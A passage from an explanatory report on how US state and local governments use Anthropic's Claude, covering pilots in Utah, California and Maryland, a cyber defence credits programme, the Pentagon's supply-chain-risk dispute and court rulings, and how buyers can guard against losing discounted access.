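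The calculation doesn't account for code quality. Napier warned in his GovTech interview that it is easy to use these tools irresponsibly and "build really buggy solutions" that don't meet clients' needs. A four-week survey would miss a bug that appears months later, and taking two weeks to find and fix it would cancel out many of the saved hours. Utah plans to give developers common standards and procedures for using the tool.

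The developers seem to have liked it. Napier said they found their work more satisfying and felt more confident handling complex projects. Nearly nine in ten saw their role shifting towards directing work instead of doing it themselves. Fuller said some of the state's own AI team had doubted coding agents at first. All of this comes from the developers' managers, and a developer worried about losing their job might not have said so in a survey run by their employer.

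Anthropic repeated the 71% figure in its October announcement. Its head of central policy, Miriam Chaum, cited "over 70%" at a May event the company sponsored, according to Axios' *Utah is "leading the country economically," state Rep. Dailey-Provost says* (2026). All these mentions come from the same survey, so they don't add to the evidence.

Utah's technology leaders are recommending Claude Code for software developers across the state. Another state could get stronger evidence from a pilot of the same size by listing 100 similar programming tasks, choosing at random which ones developers may do with Claude, recording the hours each task takes, and counting the bugs found over the next three months.

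### Three cases from unnamed states

Anthropic describes three other results from state governments in its October announcement, each in a sentence or two. It doesn't name the states, so outsiders can't check the results or tell whether they come from more than one state.

A state CIO said that Claude helped the state's team respond to a ransomware attack in 8 minutes instead of the usual two to three days. Ransomware locks an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The 8 minutes probably covers only part of the response, such as working out which computers the attacker had reached, because restoring locked systems from backups usually takes much longer. A faster diagnosis could still let the team disconnect infected machines before the damage spreads. But attacks vary a lot in size, and the team might have dealt with this one unusually quickly without Claude.

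In another case, a developer moved nearly 900 API methods to a new framework in two days, for a project planned to take a month. An API method is a single operation that one program can trigger in another, such as looking up a driving licence. Moving hundreds of them is repetitive work, which suits an AI model well. However, the month was only a plan, and it may have included testing that the two days did not. Over two eight-hour days, the developer would have had about a minute to check each method, so the result depends heavily on whether the state had automated tests to catch mistakes.

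An IT director also used Claude Code to document 12 repositories of old code. Claude mapped 467 database tables and flagged 27 risks. Anthropic doesn't say how long this took or how many of the risks were real. This may still be the easiest of the three results for other governments to reproduce. Many run old programs whose developers have retired, and a wrong description does less harm than a wrong change to the program, as long as someone checks the description against the code before relying on it.

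### The cyber defence programme

Anthropic launched a programme in June 2026 to help state, local, tribal and territorial governments find and fix weaknesses in their systems. According to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, the company committed up to $15 million in credits for using Claude. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each. Larger local bodies, including special districts that run power, water, transit or ports, may get additional places.

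Governments join in groups and get weekly training and support from Anthropic's technical staff, along with written procedures for common security tasks. If the credits count at list price, $100,000 would cover a year's planned usage for the example county with 20 programmers.

News reports disagree about which models the programme includes. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) refers to Mythos. StateScoop reported that participants would use publicly available models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and that the programme was separate from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos. StateScoop is probably right, since it attributes the distinction to Anthropic. GovTech also reported a cap of 100 members. If all 100 received the full $100,000, the credits would total $10 million of the $15 million.

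StateScoop linked the programme to cuts in federal support for states, including to a cybersecurity grant programme and a centre where states share information about attacks. Jenkins (2026) reported for Pluribus News that Utah already uses an AI tool to scan its network traffic and server logs every day, but that Fuller worried this wasn't enough. Some experts thought states had six to nine months before hackers got access to frontier models, which would be between December 2026 and March 2027, counting from Jenkins's June report.

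#### Did more than half the states take part?

Anthropic said on 27 October that more than half of US states, and some of the largest localities, "participated" in the programme. It linked the claim to its 8 October announcement. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, Anthropic said in that announcement that it had "offered" models and technical support to more than half the states, some of which may have declined.

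The difference may just be loose wording, but "participated" could mean anything from scanning all of a state's public websites to sending two people to a training session. Anthropic also held security briefings in May for more than 100 public sector technology officials, according to Jenkins, though it may not count those as part of the programme. StateScoop named only California and Texas as members.

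Texas takes part through Texas Cyber Command, the state's cybersecurity agency. Its chief, TJ White, said the partnership would help the state outpace new threats. Vitaliy Panych, California's chief information security officer, said governments and AI developers had to work together because attackers would move quickly. Both men were explaining why they joined at the start of the programme, so they had no results to report yet.

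#### What has it found?

Anthropic said one state's security team found more than 40 vulnerabilities in the state's systems within hours, StateScoop reported. The company didn't name the state or say how serious the vulnerabilities were. They could have been anything from flaws that let an attacker read tax records to outdated settings on an internal test server. The state also had to confirm which ones were real and fix them.

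Fixing vulnerabilities may be harder than finding them. Anthropic (2026) wrote on 8 October that the partners in Project Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. A small city with two IT staff could end up with a long list of vulnerabilities and nobody free to fix them. Such a city may benefit more from the weekly support than from the credits, and the number of vulnerabilities fixed would be a better measure of the programme than the number found.

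On the same day, Anthropic introduced a separate programme for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. It brings in security companies including CrowdStrike and Dragos, and is starting with "a small cohort of providers", in the company's words as quoted by Johnson. A city that runs its own water supply might eventually benefit.

### California

California has named more uses of Claude than any other state, but it hasn't published the number of users or any measured results. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026) lists these:

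- Engaged California, an online platform where residents discuss public policy, uses Claude to help run the discussions.
- The Department of Technology and the Office of Emergency Services use Claude to scan the state's code for weaknesses and fix them.
- The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses it to improve customer service and shorten waits.
- The Department of Health Care Services, which runs the country's largest Medicaid programme, uses it for internal work.

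The state also used Claude to develop Poppy, an AI assistant for its employees that it began testing in September 2025. Smart Cities Dive reported that Claude powers Poppy, which would mean that every employee who asks Poppy a question is using Claude. Those employees may not be using Claude if the state used it only to build Poppy.

Most of these uses began before California negotiated its half-price deal in June, and Constantin described them as "a patchwork of individual agency experiments". Shorter waits at the DMV are still only a goal. The department could show whether it is meeting that goal by publishing average waiting times from before and after it introduced Claude, ideally with figures from offices that don't use it yet.

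California has said more than Utah about the risk to jobs. The California Department of Technology says Claude is meant to assist employees, not replace them, and Governor Gavin Newsom said the same when he announced the deal. In May, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare for AI's effects on workers. About a week before announcing the deal, the state launched a website to track job losses linked to AI. StateScoop reported that agencies remain responsible for the accuracy of what they produce with AI and that the state will review each use separately.

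Neither the Governor's Office nor the Department of Technology quotes a union or an employee who uses Claude. Their assurances also don't rule out gradual job losses, because a department could keep all its current employees but not replace those who leave if Claude does part of their work. A union would probably want a commitment on staffing levels as well as a promise that Claude won't replace anyone.

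### Maryland

Maryland started using Claude with the public earlier than most states. In June 2025, it launched a bilingual chatbot to answer questions about SUN Bucks, a programme that helps families buy food for their children during the summer. Later that year, it announced a wider partnership, supported by the Rockefeller Foundation, with Anthropic and Percepta, a company that sends engineers to help organisations adopt AI.

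*Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership*, from the Governor's Office, credits the chatbot with reducing calls while "helping more than 600,000 Marylanders" receive $72.5 million in benefits. The 600,000 is almost certainly the number of children in the SUN Bucks programme, not the number of chatbot users, because the programme pays $120 per child and $72.5 million divided by $120 is about 604,000. Many of those children would have received the money automatically, without anyone in the family asking a question. The fall in calls is better evidence of the chatbot's effect, but neither the Governor's Office nor Anthropic says how large it was.

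The wider partnership covers Maryland's benefits system, the Department of Labor, the Department of the Environment and the Governor's Innovation Team. Anthropic says a new assistant will help residents apply for food aid, Medicaid and cash assistance, and point out other programmes they may qualify for. Caseworkers will also use Claude to check documents, such as proof of income. The state handles more than 150,000 such documents a month by hand.

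Using Claude to check documents could save a lot of time for very little money. If each document is 3,000 tokens long and Claude writes a 200-token answer, checking 150,000 documents a month with Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $720 at the GSA discount. If Claude saved a caseworker two minutes on each, the state would save 5,000 hours a month.

Mistakes are a bigger concern than the price. If Claude misread 1% of the documents, it would make 1,500 errors a month, and some could delay a family's food aid or lead the state to pay someone who doesn't qualify. The risk will depend heavily on whether caseworkers still look at every document or only the ones Claude flags. The announcements describe plans, and neither gives the number of employees who will have Claude, the cost of the partnership or an error rate.

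Benefits staff in other states may also get help from Claude through a non-profit, Code for America. StateScoop reported that it began working with Anthropic in May 2026 on the SNAP Policy Navigator, which helps caseworkers interpret the rules of SNAP, the main federal food aid programme. Explaining rules seems a safer first use of Claude than deciding who gets benefits, because a caseworker can check Claude's explanation against the rule.

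### Cities, counties, schools and tribes

Named users are much harder to find below state level. In its October announcement, Anthropic mentions "some of the largest localities" in its cyber defence programme but doesn't name any. It gives no example of a school district, tribe or territory using Claude.

Cities are at least interested in Claude. The Florida League of Cities' *Using Claude* (2026) is a guide for staff and officials whose city "has decided to try Claude" or who are exploring it by themselves. It explains how to write good requests and where Claude can help with municipal work. The League presumably expected enough readers to justify writing the guide, but its publication doesn't show how many cities have paid for accounts.

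Some large cities have chosen other suppliers. San Francisco agreed in summer 2025 to give its employees Microsoft's Copilot, and San Jose works with several AI companies, according to Smart Cities Dive. Both cities can also buy Claude through California's deal. Cities whose staff already have one assistant have less reason to pay for a second, so Anthropic may find it easier to sell them Claude Code for programmers than general accounts for all employees.

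The published examples probably make Claude look more successful than it is on average. Anthropic chooses which customers to feature, and officials announce projects they are proud of. A county that tried Claude and stopped using it would have little reason to announce it. A government considering Claude should ask Anthropic for references from customers of a similar size, and ask those customers which uses they gave up.

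### Orders since 27 October

Everything described above began before the GSA discount, so it doesn't show how state and local governments have used the discount. Maryland's chatbot dates from 2025, Utah ran its pilot in early 2026, and California has its own agreement.

The lack of announced orders is weak evidence of low demand, because only about five weeks had passed by early December. A county that decided to buy Claude on the day of the announcement might still be collecting quotes or waiting for a board meeting. Most states begin their budget year in July, so an agency that needs new money may not be able to place a large order until summer 2027. Governments with free credits from the cyber defence programme have little reason to pay for the same work until the credits run out. Those that use Claude through Amazon or Google have been waiting for the discount to become available to them.

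Small orders may also go unreported. A $10,000 purchase often needs no vote, and a county's spending records might show only a payment to Carahsoft for software. GSA should eventually have better information, because sellers must report their sales under the Multiple Award Schedule. Until it publishes figures for Claude, a reporter or resident could use public records law to ask a state for its orders. Utah would be a sensible place to start, since its officials already want to give Claude Code to developers across the state.

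## Could discounted access be withdrawn or run out?

Yes. The discount ends on 31 January 2029 unless GSA and Anthropic renew it, and a state could also lose access to Claude. The federal government restricted access in two ways in 2026. GSA removed Claude from the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS) for about five weeks, which closed one purchasing route but left Claude on sale elsewhere. The Commerce Department later forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days, which made them unavailable through any purchasing route.

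### The dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto over the military and gave the company until 27 February 2026 to accept.

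When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave those that already relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert sensitive systems.

GSA announced the same day that it was removing Anthropic from the MAS and from USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. This is probably why GSA's purchasing page of that date named Gemini and ChatGPT but not Claude. Trump had addressed only federal agencies, but states and cities also order from the MAS, so they could no longer buy Claude that way either.

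Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction that paused the government's actions. GSA said in early April that it was restoring Claude to the MAS, but it didn't say what had happened to orders that buyers had already placed.

### Where the court cases stand

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It has won in one and lost in the other.

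On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it and had denied it a fair process. She also found that GSA and several other agencies had acted unlawfully when they cut Anthropic off.

The government argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to tamper with future versions of Claude. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers called AI models too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware. Lin was not persuaded that the fear was genuine. The official who called Anthropic an unacceptable threat on 2 March emailed the company two days later to say that they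 were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the label under the other law on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the free speech and due process arguments that Lin had accepted.

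The majority of the judges said a supplier can be a supply chain risk without having bad intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not with a company openly enforcing its contract. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for other commercial suppliers.

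On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) says in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

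Lin's decision may not be final either. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. An earlier appeal, against the March injunction, was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

For now, Lin's ruling stops GSA from carrying out Trump's order, but it doesn't require GSA to keep selling Claude. Agencies can still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic, and GSA's standard cancellation clause normally lets either side end a MAS contract on 30 days' notice. GSA seems unlikely to cancel soon, since it agreed to the new discount a month after the Pentagon's win in the D.C. Circuit.

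### The June model withdrawal

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

California announced its half-price deal at the end of June, while those models were still unavailable. The deal couldn't give the state access to models that Anthropic wasn't allowed to offer.

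Governments could presumably keep using Anthropic's other models. An office with a tool built around a withdrawn model would have had to move it to a less capable one and check that the results were still good enough. The Lawfare article argues that the government now has a licensing system for advanced models in practice, so a similar withdrawal could happen again. The newest and most capable models are probably most at risk, which is another reason to use a cheaper model for routine work.

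### What each event would mean for a buyer

The table shows the likely effects if similar events happened under the current agreement.

| Event | County buying through the MAS | County buying directly from Anthropic | State with its own contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA removes Claude from the MAS | Can't place new orders | Keeps Claude, but might lose the discount | Little or no effect |
| The President orders federal agencies to stop using Claude | No effect unless GSA also removes it from the MAS | No direct effect | No direct effect |
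| The Pentagon bans its contractors from dealing with Anthropic | The reseller may stop selling Claude | May lose products that depend on other companies | Depends on who supplies Claude |
| The Commerce Department forces a model off the market | Loses the model | Loses the model | Loses the model |
| The GSA discount expires | Pays more | Probably pays more | No effect on its own price |

The ban on Pentagon contractors dealing with Anthropic could have done the most damage. Hegseth announced in February that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on unrelated work. Amazon, Google and Palantir all have military contracts. Claude for Government runs in Palantir's environment, so a police department could have lost access even if it had bought the product directly from Anthropic.

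Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a ban. But some companies had reacted before any court ruled. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration. A nervous reseller could likewise stop offering Claude to counties before it legally has to.

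Public universities with Pentagon research contracts should ask the Pentagon's contracting officer whether their researchers may use Claude on that work. After labelling Anthropic a risk, the Pentagon prohibited its contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The universities' admissions offices can probably use Claude as before.

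The label doesn't seem to have worried California. Chris Given, the state's chief information officer, told Politico that it "just didn't come up" in the contract negotiations, Constantin reported.

### Orders already placed

If GSA removed Claude from the MAS again, a county that had already placed an order could probably keep using it. Clause 52.216-22 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which is usual for this type of contract, requires the seller to complete any order placed before the contract ended, on the contract's terms. GSA has generally limited this to five years after the contract's end.

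The county's position is less certain if GSA removes only Claude and leaves the rest of the reseller's contract in place, as it may have done in February. GSA is also rewriting its purchasing rules. The county's order should therefore require the seller to keep supplying Claude at the agreed price for the full term, even if GSA removes Claude from the catalogue.

A one-year order would have covered the five-week gap in 2026. A county ordering month by month would have had to buy Claude another way or stop using it. A blanket purchase agreement might not have helped much, because each purchase under it is a new order.

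A purchase order can require the seller to give a refund if the government forces a model off the market, though it can't oblige the seller to keep supplying that model. If a county has prepaid $20,000 for usage and the only model suitable for its work is withdrawn, it should be able to get the unused money back.

### When the discount expires

Claude should still work on 1 February 2029, but governments would presumably pay the list price. An agency paying $6,000 a month with the discount would pay $10,000 for the same usage.

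The date falls partway through the budget year in the many states whose budget year runs from July to June. If the agency budgets $6,000 a month for the whole year, it will have $72,000 but need $92,000, because it will pay the discounted price for seven months and the full price for five. Its legislature will probably vote on that budget in spring 2028, long before anyone knows whether GSA will renew the discount.

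GSA told Wilkinson that it would renew expiring agreements "where appropriate". The $1 offer to federal agencies was extended twice, and agencies learned what would replace it only four days before it was due to end, so states may also get little notice in 2029. The next president will take office on 20 January 2029, 11 days before the discount expires, and new leaders at GSA may have different priorities.

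OpenAI's discount ends a month before Anthropic's. This could help buyers, since both companies may be competing for government customers at the same time. It also means a state can't assume it can avoid Anthropic's full price by switching to discounted ChatGPT.

### Do steep discounts lock buyers in?

A low price encourages an office to build its work around a product, and switching may then be expensive when the price rises. Staff learn how to get good answers from Claude, and programmers connect it to the office's files and write instructions that suit it. Those skills, connections and instructions may not work as well with another model.

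Suppose moving a county's document-checking tool to another model would cost $30,000 in programming and testing, and losing the discount would add $20,000 a year to the county's Claude bill. Even if the other model cost the same as discounted Claude, the county would need 18 months to recover the cost of switching, and many counties in that position would stay with Claude and pay the higher price.

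Ask Sage, which sells government customers access to several companies' models through one platform, protested the $1 deals in 2025. It had an obvious commercial interest, because a company charging ordinary prices can hardly compete with a $1 product, but that doesn't make the concern about dependence wrong. Despite the protest, federal agencies could still get Claude for $1 until October 2026.

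GSA replies that OneGov doesn't lock buyers in, which is true of the contract terms. The Claude agreement has no minimum spend, and GSA offers the same governments a discount on ChatGPT. A county can stop using Claude at any time without owing Anthropic for future usage, although it may not get back fees it has already paid.

In practice, leaving can be much harder, as federal agencies found in February. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, but Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using it. Three days after his order, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it didn't already have a complete list of either. Trade associations told the California court that some contractors would have to re-engineer their products to keep their Pentagon contracts.

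The risk is smaller with a 40% discount than it was with the $1 offer. A county that pays $6 for every $10 of usage has a reason to drop projects that aren't worth the money, and its costs would rise by two-thirds if the discount ended. A federal office with the $1 offer had little reason to drop such projects, and it now has to pay for every token.

### How a buyer can protect itself

The easiest precaution is for a county to save its instructions to Claude, important conversations and any documents Claude produces in ordinary file formats, somewhere the county controls. If the instructions for checking a building permit exist only in an employee's Claude account, the county will have to write them again when it changes supplier.

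A county that builds its own software can also design it to work with several models. If its programmers keep all communication with Claude in one small part of the program, they can switch to another model without rewriting the rest. They would still need to test the new model, because the same instructions can produce different results. Running 50 real tasks through a competitor's model twice a year would show whether it was good enough to replace Claude. Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI both offer models from several companies, which makes switching easier for governments that already use them.

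The county should limit renewal in the order itself. It can rule out automatic renewal and require the seller to give 90 days' notice of a new price. It could also ask for a cap on price increases, though the seller may refuse or charge more for it.

A long order protects a county if Claude leaves the MAS, but it could also tie the county to a product it no longer wants. Because the agreement has no minimum spend, the county can ask for a two-year order with a spending cap and no obligation to spend. It should avoid paying user fees or buying tokens for the full two years in advance.

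How much of this preparation is worthwhile depends on what would happen if Claude became unavailable. A parks department can write its own newsletters for a few weeks. A benefits office that uses Claude to check thousands of documents a month needs a second model it has already tested, or enough trained caseworkers to check them by hand.
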